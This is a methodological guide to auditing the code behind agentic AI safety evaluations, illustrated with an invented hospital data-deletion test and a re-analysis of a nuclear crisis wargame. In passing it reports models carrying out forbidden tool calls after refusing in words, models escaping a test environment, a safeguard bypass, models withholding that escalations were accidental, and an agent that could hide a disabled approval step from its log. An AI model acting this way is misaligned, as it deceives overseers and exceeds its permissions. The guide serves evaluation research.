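# Auditing the Code Behind Safety Evaluations of AI Agents

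## What the code of an agent safety evaluation does

An AI agent is a language model that a program connects to tools, such as a command line or an email account, and calls repeatedly until a job ends. An agentic safety evaluation tests such a system for dangerous abilities or conduct. The evaluators give the agent a job in a real or simulated setting, let it act, and count how often it does something it should not, such as breaking into a machine outside its assignment. They normally publish the result as a percentage next to the model's name.

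Such percentages support different kinds of claim. A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something, a propensity evaluation measures how likely it is to do it, and a safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections around the model withstand attack. Official guidance distinguishes these types, as in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) from NAAIMES, an international network of public AI institutes.

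Safety testing used to consist mostly of typing dangerous requests to a model and noting whether it refused. Those refusals are a poor guide to what the same model does with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared the two on 2,304 prompts and found models that refused an unsafe request in chat but made the tool call anyway, in some cases for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused in words while carrying out the forbidden action through tool calls. They still counted 219 such cases across the six models when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) stressed safety.

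So evaluators have to watch an agent's actions, and those actions need somewhere to happen. A language model by itself produces only text. When an agent deletes a file, the model writes a string of characters, a parser recognises the string as a call to a delete tool, a program deletes the file or simulates the deletion, and more code passes the result back to the model. Ordinary software handles every step after the model writes the string, and developers have to choose how that software works. All the code that runs an evaluation is called the harness.

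### One invented run

Suppose a research group wants to know whether a model will destroy protected records when they prevent it from completing a task. (The example is fictional, but the parts of the test are common.) The model plays a hospital's operations agent and has to free 40 gigabytes on a file server before the nightly backup. A folder of audit records takes up most of the space, and the instructions forbid deleting it without a records officer's consent. The officer, a scripted character, never answers. The group does 100 runs and reports that the model destroyed protected records in 30% of them.

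The first part of the harness to run is the scaffold, which makes a model an agent. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that calls the model. Here it sends the role and the rules, then the job, then descriptions of two tools, one for running commands and one for messaging the officer. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a typical loop. The model replies with some commentary and usually a tool call, the scaffold returns the tool's output to the model, and the cycle repeats. When a reply contains no tool call, the scaffold inserts a message such as "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In UK AISI's hacking exercises, this message just keeps the agent working. On the hospital server, it could create the finding, because a model that stops to ask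 in plain text whether it may delete the folder has made no tool call and so receives the message. Without the message, the percentage might well fall.

The model's first reply is a command that lists the largest folders. What it writes depends on the model and on the run configuration, which includes the model version, temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word), token and step limits, number of runs, and computing resources. The configuration also includes reasoning effort, roughly how much the model thinks before it replies. If the group never set it, the code used a default parameter, and the same model might have behaved differently at higher effort. NAAIMES also warns that hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

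The agent's commands run in an environment, which includes the files, services and other parties the agent interacts with. The rule engine is the part of the environment's code that determines the consequences of each action. In 9 of the 100 runs, the model issues a general clean-up command without naming the audit folder, and the rule engine deletes every file older than a year, including audit records. If the rule had skipped protected folders, those nine runs would have ended harmlessly. Some rules also override the model's choices. In the nuclear crisis simulation in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the code occasionally replaces the chosen action with a more escalatory one.

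Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations, lets evaluators cap a run's time, messages, model calls, tokens or cost. A run that hits a cap still gets a score, but UK AISI's *Setting Limits* notes that the score is "nearly always" incorrect. In a test of ability, that makes the model look weaker. The hospital test counts harm, so a run interrupted with the folder still in place counts as good behaviour. The group capped each run at 30 messages, and 12 runs hit the cap while the agent was still looking for space. One model call often produces several messages, so a run can reach the cap in far fewer than 30 calls. With a cap of 100, some of those 12 runs might have ended with the agent deleting the folder.

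The scorer, which is either code or a second model acting as judge, then labels the trajectory. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including messages, tool calls, results and changes to the environment. A scorer can check what the agent said and did or the final state of the environment, and the two checks can disagree. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. The hospital scorer compares the audit folder before and after the run. It finds records missing in 24 runs, which are the 15 in which the model named the folder and the 9 clean-ups. A scorer that checked the commands would have found only the 15. Somebody who read the clean-up rule and the before-and-after check separately would probably pass both, but together they attribute nine deletions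 to the model that it never specified.

Last, a script averages the labels. Every run has to open with a plan in a fixed format, and in 20 runs the scorer could not parse one, mostly because the model declined in ordinary prose to touch a hospital server without a human's approval. The script dropped these 20 runs as invalid, which leaves 24 deletions in 80 runs, or 30%. Including them lowers the rate to 24%, and also excluding the nine clean-ups from the deletions lowers it to 15%. The group could also have reported the chance of at least one deletion in several runs, which is how UK AISI reports success on its hacking exercises. At a rate of 0.3 per run, and if the runs are independent, the same model has about a 97% chance of at least one deletion in ten runs (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

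### Two meanings of "harness"

Evaluation reports use the word "harness" in two senses. Anthropic distinguishes an "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that runs tests end to end, from an "agent harness", which is another name for the scaffold. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" for only the model-facing part, which consists of prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, complain that the term has no settled definition. Their own definition excludes the environment but includes the sandbox, which isolates an agent's code from everything else.

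This matters in practice. A developer who promises to disclose the harness may, in the narrow sense, publish the prompts and tools and leave out the rule engine and the scorer. From here on, "harness" has the wide sense and "scaffold" the narrow one. Other words shift too:

| Term used here | Anthropic | OpenAI | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| harness | evaluation harness | evaluation setup | evaluation code |
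| scaffold | agent harness, or scaffold | harness | scaffold |
| scorer | grader | scorer | grader, or LLM-as-a-judge |
| trajectory | transcript, trace or trajectory | trajectory | transcript or logs |

A score depends on both the model and the harness, in either sense of "harness". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks under one scaffold and 55.4% under another, in a field where papers present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances. Gertler and colleagues cite scores of 2% and 12% for the same model on mobile-app tasks, though that comparison did not hold computing effort equal. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), changing only the format of the question shifted safety scores by about 5 to 20 points.

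*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two further terms that set the standard for a harness. A test has task validity when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the property under test. It has outcome validity when the scorer reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Zhu and colleagues had tests of ability in mind, but the definitions also apply to safety tests, where "completing the task" often means doing the harmful thing. In the nine clean-ups, the test lacks task validity because the records disappear even though the model showed no willingness to destroy them. If an agent had moved the records to another disk and the scorer had labelled them destroyed, the test would have lacked outcome validity instead.

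### Four kinds of finding

Every setting in the hospital harness was either chosen deliberately or left in by accident, and an auditor who just lists them all as "problems" will be unfair to the authors and of little use to readers. It is important to establish what readers knew about each setting.

Evaluators disclose some design choices in their published results. If the group reports in its headline that the model destroyed records when its supervisor did not answer, readers know that the test was designed with a silent supervisor. A critic may find that design unrealistic, but both sides of the argument have the same facts. In a real example, UK AISI's write-up of its hacking exercises gives the stopping rule. An attempt ended when the model gave the correct answer, filled its context window (the most text it can take in at once) or reached 2.5 million tokens.

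Suppose instead that the clean-up rule appears in an appendix, while the abstract says only that the model destroyed records. The authors haven't hidden the rule, but most people who repeat the 30% figure will never learn of it. Fixing this takes a more careful headline claim and may not require new runs.

Dropping the 20 runs, however, is an undisclosed choice if no document mentions it, and only someone with the code or the logs can discover it. There may be a decent reason for it, since an unreadable plan is weak evidence about anything, so the auditor should ask before drawing conclusions. Public code may not reveal such choices either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions that the company's internal version of one grader lacked a check that the published version made. Both the appendix rule and the dropped runs are hidden assumptions, meaning choices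 in the code that the finding depends on but that are not stated alongside it.

A bug is code that does something its author did not intend. If the clean-up rule was meant to skip the audit folder but failed because of a misspelt path, the same nine deletions come from a bug. Bugs can have a large effect on scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score was 95% after repairs, but Anthropic had also switched to a less constrained scaffold. The 53-point gain therefore combines corrected errors with a change of design, and it doesn't show how much the bugs alone had lowered the score. It is often impossible to tell a bug from an undisclosed choice by reading the code itself, but the comments, the history of changes and writing to the author can help.

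### Errors in both directions

Faulty evaluation code can understate danger as well as exaggerate it. When UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, it found that one model had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The model kept submitting apologies through the tool meant for answers. A bare success rate would have counted those attempts as inability, making the model look safer because it seemed unable to hack. UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had declined.

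The opposite error is also possible. After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the ChatGPT product's scaffold and system prompt. Quoting the research figure for the product would make it look far too dangerous, while quoting the product figure for the model would greatly understate the risk to anyone who plans to run it in other code. Gertler and colleagues caution that the ratio is specific to that evaluation, which seems right, but even a much smaller ratio would be enough to reverse a verdict.

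An auditor cannot tell from the type of an error which way it shifts the result. A short message limit makes an agent look both less capable and less harmful. Excluding refusals raises a harm rate, while counting them lowers a capability score. Propensity findings deserve the most suspicion because they have the least guidance. NAAIMES excludes propensity evaluations from its scope, and OpenAI says its playbook does not resolve how outside testers should handle them.

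An auditor first reads the exact wording of the claim, because it determines which choices matter, and obtains the code, settings and logs behind the claim. The auditor then reads the environment rules, defaults, limits, hard-coded lists, prompts, tools and scorer, and checks that the agent could not escape the test environment or reach the scorer. Next, the auditor tests the audit itself with re-runs, log reading and AI reviewers, and finally judges whether anyone should cite the finding.

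## Fixing the claim and obtaining the code, settings and logs

Suppose someone has read the hospital study and wants to write that "the model destroys protected records 30% of the time". The audit is of that sentence. It gives no model version, scaffold, environment or number of runs, so it is hard to say what in the code would make it false. A version that somebody could check is longer (its version number and date are as fictional as the rest of the example):

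> Version 2.1 of the model was run 100 times in March 2026 at default reasoning effort. In each run, it had to free space on a simulated hospital server, and a records officer never replied. Whenever the model stopped without calling a tool, the scaffold prompted it to proceed. Audit records were missing at the end of 24 runs. In 9 of those, the model had run a general clean-up command that did not name the records.

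Few people will quote all of that, but a shorter statement can still be accurate. For example, "With a supervisor who never answered, the model deleted protected records by name in 15 of 100 runs" remains true once readers know about the clean-up rule and the dropped runs.

At the start of an audit, nobody outside the research group knows about that rule or those runs. The auditor therefore writes the long version with blanks and requests the information needed to fill each one. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations similarly lists what a report should state: the claim, the content of the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the behaviour, and the checks for distorted results.

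### Matching the harness to the claim

The same runs can support one claim and be useless for another.

OpenAI recommends showing what a model can do by testing it in the strongest credible setup, with the tools, scaffold and budget that a capable user would have. It cites a UK AISI test on simulated computer networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result supports a claim that the model can do at least this much with this budget. Auditors should most closely scrutinize claims that a model cannot do something, because a better scaffold may refute them.

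To compare two models, evaluators need the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and either one shared scaffold or a set of scaffolds chosen in advance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts either design. In the second, evaluators test every model with every scaffold and count how often the ranking flips. Adding one search subagent to otherwise identical infrastructure reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of programming tasks. If evaluators use only one scaffold, a claim that model A is more dangerous than model B is supported only for that scaffold.

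To show that safeguards hold, testers need to attack them as strongly as the relevant attacker could, including with custom code. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a prompt pattern that bypassed them, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from turn to turn. Testing only with hand-typed prompts would have supported a narrower claim. But OpenAI points out that testers with far more budget than a realistic attacker will overstate the danger.

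The hospital claim is about what a model tends to do, and OpenAI's guidance leaves open how to test such a claim. A sensible rule is to test with the scaffold and system prompt of the product the claim is about, or to name the research scaffold in the claim. The choice can change the result greatly, as OpenAI's own result fell more than 100-fold between its research setup and its product setup. A harness tuned to draw out bad behaviour measures whether someone could get the model to delete the records, and readers can easily mistake that for how often the model would delete them.

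### What to request

The auditor should ask for eight things:

- The code at a named commit, which identifies one exact state of a repository. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe an afternoon spent on two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The two reports had used different scaffolds. The version label on the official scaffold had also moved in the meantime, and they still could not tell which report to cite.
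- The container digest. Evaluations usually run in a container, a packaged copy of an operating system and its software. A digest identifies the exact contents, whereas the owner of a tag such as "latest" can point it at different contents next week.
- The prompts, word for word, including tool descriptions and any message that the scaffold inserts. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 agents settle on a shared name. The original prompt treated the model as an outside observer of the game. When they addressed it as a player instead, the share of runs that ended on the name agents individually favour rose from 0.35 to 1.00, with 20 runs per version. They used a different model from the original study, so the size of the effect may not carry over.
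- The run configuration, with the defaults written out. Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, a war game between two models, requested "high" reasoning effort for 15 models through three providers. For most of them Ricci could not verify what the setting did.
- The run dates. Providers silently point a model name at a newer version, so two papers six months apart may have tested different models under one name.
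- The scorer's version. If a model did the judging, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, also want the judge's input, rubric and decision in the log.
- All trajectories, including runs that crashed, timed out or that the authors excluded. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and testing. None reports the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. They also compared two systems built on GPT-4o, one of which had submitted nothing for 50 of 500 tasks and the other for 4. The gap between them was 15.6 points with missing answers counted as failures and 13.3 points with those answers left out.
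- The analysis scripts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) concerns estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by how long it takes a human. Correcting a mistake in the statistical model cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

For the hospital claim, the environment code would show the clean-up rule, and the averaging script would show the 20 dropped runs. Only the trajectories would show that most of those runs were refusals.

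### What twelve benchmark papers disclosed

Published papers supply few of these items. In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight on agent benchmarks and four on static tests, in which a model only answers questions. One auditor went through each paper and its public repository once and scored five fields as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed). A paper's score is the unweighted average of the fields that apply to it.

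| Field | What the auditor looked for | Mean, 8 agent papers | Mean, 4 static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | version, subset of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | scaffold, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, container digest | 0.44 | does not apply |
| Inference settings | model, software that runs it, sampling, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
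| Failure breakdown | named categories with counts, tied to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Whole paper | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave a container digest. Several gave a tag, and many gave neither. The public instructions for MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, tell users to build the container themselves, and the digest will differ between builds.

SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software projects, shows how the scoring works. Its paper gives the number of problems (2,294) and a clear pass rule, but no version for the data or the grader, so it got 0.5 for identity. It got 0 for the harness because it describes no scaffold, tools, stopping rule or container. The auditor considered marking this field as not applicable because the SWE-bench team had only prompted models for a patch, which would have raised the average slightly. The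 paper got 0.5 for inference settings because it states that the models used greedy decoding (always taking the likeliest next token) and made one attempt per problem, but omits the date and the software that ran the open model. It reports the cost of training a model but not of running the tests, and it discusses typical mistakes without counting them, so the last two fields got 0. The average is 0.20.

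The SWE-bench paper's 0.5 for inference settings looks inconsistent. The audit's written rules give full marks to a paper that names the sampling method and the number of attempts per task, and the SWE-bench paper does both. The paper for AgentBench, a collection of eight test environments, got 1 even though it omits the date and the software, as the SWE-bench paper does. Treating the two equally would either raise SWE-bench's overall score to 0.30 or lower AgentBench's, the highest of the agent papers, from 0.70 to 0.60. Moghadasi and Ghaderi flag the AgentBench score as borderline and accept that a second auditor could change two or three scores.

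I'd also dispute their account of the gap between agent and static papers.

They attribute part of the gap to the harness field, which only agent papers have. But agent papers average 0.44 on that field, above their overall mean, so excluding it would lower their mean to 0.36. The gap comes from cost, identity and failure breakdowns.

All twelve papers introduce tests of ability, so the mean scores are weak evidence about safety evaluations. A low score does not imply careless work, and every 0 marked an omission rather than a false statement. The result on digests is the most reliable, because a digest is either present or absent.

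### Two proposals for better records

Software could write most of this record automatically while an evaluation runs. The portable harness specification that Gertler and colleagues propose would record, for each release of an agent product, its name, version and paired model, and then eight components:

- planning and stopping rules
- context and memory
- tools
- standing instructions
- the sandbox
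- permissions
- checks and logs
- run-time handling, such as retries and timeouts

The record would also list which parts of the configuration may change. For each run, it would include the starting configuration, every material change and the person or program that requested it, and the final configuration and outcome. These details matter because some agents now edit their own tools and settings.

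Gertler and colleagues treat the sandbox and permissions separately because either can fail without the other. The hospital agent stayed inside its sandbox throughout, but no permission rule blocked it from deleting the audit folder. However, Gertler and colleagues don't count the environment as part of the harness, so their specification would omit the clean-up rule. The specification also depends on honest recording. An agent that can switch off an approval step could leave that change out of the log, so they want the log kept where the agent cannot write to it and compared with independent observations.

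ODD+LLM, the proposal from Downes and colleagues, extends ODD, the standard template for describing simulations of many interacting agents, with five blocks:

| Block | What it would record |
|---|---|
| A. Architecture | memory, available actions, how the agent decides |
| B. Identity | the persona and its exact wording |
| C. Inference | version, provider, access date and sampling for every model, including judges |
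| D. Behaviour | for each model call, how code builds the prompt, parses the reply and handles failures, and how often failures occur |
| E. Validation | number of repetitions, baselines, sensitivity checks |

ODD+LLM is the better fit for simulations such as Payne's nuclear crisis because it keeps the template's sections on the simulated world, where researchers can describe a rule engine.

Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations to see whether a reader could rebuild the main model call from the paper and its linked material. For 77% of the items on building prompts and handling replies, a reader would have had to guess at least some detail. No paper specified its main call completely, and 93% did not report how often parsing failed. One person classified the items, and Downes and colleagues describe the 77% figure as indicative.

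There is less evidence that the template would help. In the naming game, reconstructions that resolved unclear points differently produced results within statistical noise of each other. The large effect came from ignoring the observer instruction, which the original paper states. This supports giving each instruction a fixed place where readers will look for it, but nobody has tested whether people rebuild simulations more accurately from a completed template.

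Neither proposal would preserve whole trajectories. The rollout cards of Masters and colleagues would preserve them, along with the scoring rule and a list of everything the score left out.

### What partial access allows

Auditors rarely get everything on the list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes source code, documentation and logs as "outside-the-box" access, separate from access to a model's internals, and describes it as highly limited at present. For investigations after incidents, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes classifying access by the material an investigator has, regardless of the investigator's role. The same approach suits audits, because a regulator who has only the paper can establish no more than any other reader.

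An auditor who has only the paper can compare the headline with the methods and appendices and list what is missing. This may be enough to reject an overstated sentence, such as one that doesn't mention that the supervisor was silent. But the auditor cannot confirm the finding this way, because when a paper omits a setting, the omission is no evidence of what the setting was.

An auditor who has the code but no logs can find a rule or a scoring error and show that it could change the result, but cannot tell how often it did, if at all. When Downes and colleagues changed how their simulation handled unreadable replies, the result stayed at exactly 0.35 because fewer than 1% of replies were unreadable. The auditor also cannot be sure that the public code is the code that ran. Software can help find mismatches between a paper and its code, but connecting the code to the runs requires logs. Re-running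 the evaluation gives a new estimate, provided the model is still available.

Auditors can find many problems in an evaluation from its logs, even without its code. Kirgis and colleagues examined the prompts, logs, submissions and reference answers for τ-bench Airline, a set of 50 simulated customer-service tasks, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. Removing those tasks raised the average rate at which agents succeeded five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. Log analysis for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) showed that one agent in the official τ-bench repository had real test examples in its prompt. Without running a model again, Masters and colleagues re-analysed public records from Cartagena and Teixeira's study and found that 1,002 of the 4,855 responses with safe text came with forbidden tool calls.

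A log contains only what the harness wrote to it. If a rule engine replaces the model's action before the harness logs it, the replacement looks like the model's own action. The log also contains no evidence of rules that never fired in the recorded runs.

An auditor with supervised access can read all the material but can't take any of it away. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards that other industries already use, including on-site document rooms, temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and records of which files a visitor opened. The paper grades outside access from AL1 to AL3 by depth of model access and amount of information, and treats time as a separate constraint. For example, UK AISI and the testing group Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

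An auditor with enough time under these terms can check nearly every part of a claim, but readers have to trust the auditor's findings. The audit report should therefore list the files the auditor read and those the company withheld. Withheld evidence can change a verdict, as the evaluation group METR found when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report.

### The case for keeping code private

Authors often have a good reason to keep code private. Once a test is online, developers may train future models on it, and those models' scores will then partly reflect memorisation. In a safety test, a model that recognises the test might behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly built tasks where possible.

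Ricci's *Age of LLM* applies this argument to code. In its game, two models command armies on a 13-by-7 grid, with hidden enemy positions, diplomacy and a nuclear weapon. Ricci keeps the game engine private so that future models cannot memorise it, offers researchers access on request, and publishes replays of all 54 matches.

The replays record the board on each turn, what each side could see, and every action and message. Anyone can use them to confirm that 46 matches ended in a nuclear victory, or that the engine rejected 295 of 5,258 actions as illegal. They do not include the code that determined which actions were legal, so nobody can fully check its results from the replays. Even simple counts need care, because the raw files contain 92 launch entries for 46 launches. The software saves an extra frame to display each explosion.

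Ricci discloses several other limits:

- The engine paused and repeated a turn after three failed replies, which happened twice, and the replays omit the pauses.
- The prompt printed in the paper is a cleaned version. The one used in the matches also contained two tactical hints, including "Scout with a drone early", which may have increased scouting and tank-building.
- The matches span seven versions of the engine. Nuclear victories make up 85% of all matches but 78% of the 36 played under broadly consistent rules.
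- Ricci cannot fully rule out a selection effect in which matches were kept.

An auditor with only the replays would have missed the pauses and probably the hints.

Secrecy may also protect this benchmark less than it seems to. The published prompt sets out the rules in detail, the replays are public, and each match has a new random map, which already makes memorising a solution difficult. The contamination argument is stronger for tests with fixed tasks and answers, but even then it justifies withholding the code only from the public, not from an auditor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Kirgis and colleagues recommend redaction and restricted access for such cases. Gertler and colleagues would let developers keep source code and prompts private as long as they retain the files behind any published hashes for authorised checkers. A hash published with the result would let an auditor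 confirm later that the files haven't changed. If the authors refuse even restricted access, the auditor should treat the code as unavailable and limit the claim to what the paper and the logs support.

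## Finding rules in the environment that act for the model

An auditor who has the code should read the environment's code first, because a rule there can act in the model's place, as the hospital's clean-up rule did in nine runs. Such a rule may be only a few lines long and be described in a single sentence in an appendix.

### How to search the code

The auditor lists every function that changes the state of the environment and marks the rules that interfere with the model's actions. The auditor then compares those rules with the paper and counts the results again based on what the model chose.

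State means anything that later turns depend on, such as files, account balances, territory or messages. The quickest way to find the rules that change it is to identify the variables that store it and search for every line that writes to them. The search should also cover the code that composes the agent's next prompt, since the agent knows only what it reads about the world. A separate search for calls to the random number generator will turn up rules that apply only occasionally, which someone reading a few logs could easily miss.

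The auditor marks rules that alter, replace or forbid an action, or end the run. A common sign is a line that reassigns the variable holding the model's action, such as `action = ladder[i + shift]`. For each rule, the auditor notes what triggers it, how often it can fire, which way it shifts the result, and which parties in the simulation find out about it.

In some environments, a second language model does this job, and there is no rule to read. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) re-ran part of a wargame that Rivera and colleagues had published in 2024. At the end of each simulated day, a language model wrote an account of the state of the world, and the eight nations in the game read it before they moved again. An auditor of such a design has to read the prompt used to generate the accounts and compare a sample of them with the actions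 they describe.

The auditor should record whether each rule appears in the paper's abstract, in its main text or only in an appendix. For each action, the recount needs a log of both what the model chose and what the engine carried out. If the harness logged only what the engine carried out, the model's choice may still be in its raw replies.

### The rules of a simulated nuclear crisis

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The simulation suits this procedure well because the paper documents its rules at length and the results made international news. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, the result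 that drew the most attention.

On each turn, both sides announce an intention and then choose an action without seeing the other's choice. They pick from 30 options described in words. The code gives each option a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting positions, to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nuclear options begin at 125, the value for announcing that a state is considering nuclear weapons, and nuclear strikes begin at 450.

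| Rule | What it does | What to check in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The side with the higher action gains ground in proportion to the gap | The exact formula |
| Nuclear gate | Strategic threats (850 and 950) gain only as much ground as a 350 until a side has used tactical weapons, defined as 450 or above | Whether a threat at 850 opens the gate by itself, since 850 is above 450 |
| Attrition | Fighting wears down both sides; if both choose 1,000, conventional forces shrink by 70% in one turn | How much these losses affect later territory |
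| Accidents | Some nuclear-level actions jump one to three rungs up the ladder | Whether this happens before or after the territory calculation |
| Endings | The game stops at a territory lead of 5.0, a surrender, a mutual 1,000, the scenario's deadline or turn 40 | Who wins after a mutual 1,000 |
| Memory | Each side sees the other's last five signals and actions, and sees major breaches of trust for longer | Whether accidents appear there as choices |

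Every game also makes State A the aggressor and starts the territory balance at 0 or −0.3. All of this comes from the paper's appendices. The public repository may contain other rules and settings, and an auditor would need it to answer the questions in the last column.

The territory rule matters most for interpreting the results. A side that escalates less than its opponent loses territory, and if it loses enough, it loses the game. None of the listed rules penalises civilian deaths. Payne found it remarkable that the models never used any of the eight options for making concessions, and suggested that training may make capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Another possible explanation is the territory rule, which penalises a concession unless the opponent concedes at least as much.

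### The accident rule

When a side chooses any action of 125 or above, the engine sometimes replaces it with one that is one to three rungs higher. The chance is 5% if the model rated the risk of miscalculation as low, 10% if medium and 15% if high. The affected side learns that the escalation was an accident, but its opponent sees only the action.

Payne added the rule to simulate the fog of war. The accidents represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure, and they test whether a model will tell its opponent that a move was unintended. This is a reasonable thing to study, and no model ever disclosed an accident.

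The chance of at least one accident in a game grows with each nuclear-level action. If a side takes ten such actions and each has an accident rate of *p*, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 40% at a rate of 5%, 65% at 10% and 80% at 15%. The tournament had 46 accidents, and 18 of the 21 games (86%) had at least one.

All 46 accidents strengthened the action. Because these errors all go in the same direction, they can't cancel out over many games, so a larger tournament would have measured the bias more precisely without removing it. Payne does not explain why accidents never weaken an action, although a technical failure could also stop a missile from launching.

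A short jump up the ladder can also turn one kind of act into another. Any accident turns a threat to strike (350) into an actual strike. A three-rung jump turns moving tactical weapons forward (175) into a strike. The only rung above the final warning before a strategic attack (950) is all-out nuclear war.

Accidents affected State A 34 times and State B 12 times. Payne plausibly attributes the difference to the aggressor's more frequent nuclear-level actions, but the accident rate also depends on the model's own risk rating, which could skew the count. A model that rates the danger as high has three times as many accidents per nuclear-level action as one that rates it as low, so a more cautious assessment would make a model's record look more aggressive.

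The published totals allow a rough check of whether the code matches the description. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn. Adding both sides' last-turn actions in all 21 games brings the total to at most 310. The 46 accidents are 14.8% of 310, almost exactly the maximum rate. The models may have rated the risk as high nearly every time. If not, the two counts use different definitions or the rule caused accidents more often than it should have. An auditor could quickly find out which from the data, which include each turn's risk assessments.

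### Recounting by what the models chose

Three of the 21 games reached strategic nuclear war, the top of the ladder, but only in one did a model, Gemini, deliberately choose it. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, and accidents raised both to 1,000.

The table below repeats the exercise for other results. Each model has 14 places in the tournament because its game against itself counts twice.

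| Result | As carried out | As chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Games reaching strategic nuclear war | 3 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| GPT-5.2 reaching it | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash reaching it | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reaching it | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2's median peak action in deadline games | 900 | about 788 |
| Games with nuclear signalling by both sides | 95% | 95% |
| Games with tactical nuclear use | 95% | not known |

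The finding about deadlines still holds after correcting for accidents. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. The paper gives the range of peaks for each of the four deadline scenarios, and each scenario had two games, so the ranges give all eight values. Replacing the two accidental 1,000s with 950 and 725 lowers the median to about 788. Other accidents may have raised some of the remaining peaks, but the median would still be about 513 even if a three-rung accident had produced every one of them.

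The rule applies only to actions already at 125 or above, so the signalling figure doesn't change and accidents cannot directly explain why the models never made concessions.

The paper contains no count by chosen action, so readers can't tell whether the 95% for tactical use would hold under one. A game would drop out only if every action at 450 or above began as a lower choice that an accident raised. According to the published shares, Claude reached 450 in 12 of its 14 places, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9, a total of 32. Spread over 20 games, that means both sides reached 450 in 12 games and only one side did in the other 8. A single accident is most likely to have made the difference in those 8 games.

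Apart from the problem with accidents, the figure also counts threats as tactical use, because it includes everything at 450 or above and the options at 850 and 950 are threats. In explaining the nuclear gate, Payne notes that three times a state threatened strategic retaliation and the threat did not have its full territorial effect. Under the gate rule, this means that neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three different games and no strike followed in any of them, tactical use occurred in 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

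Counting by game also makes nuclear use seem more frequent than it was. The paper lists 28 actions at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also taken such an action on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 actions, or about 11%.

### What Payne disclosed

Payne discloses the accident rule. The paper's methods section introduces it, the appendices give its probabilities, and the text repeatedly identifies GPT-5.2's two wars as accidents. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) also told general readers that strategic bombing happened "a couple of times by accident, just once as a deliberate choice". Payne even draws a conclusion from the distinction between accident and choice, inferring that GPT-5.2's training left some real restraint because the model stopped short of the top rung when facing certain defeat.

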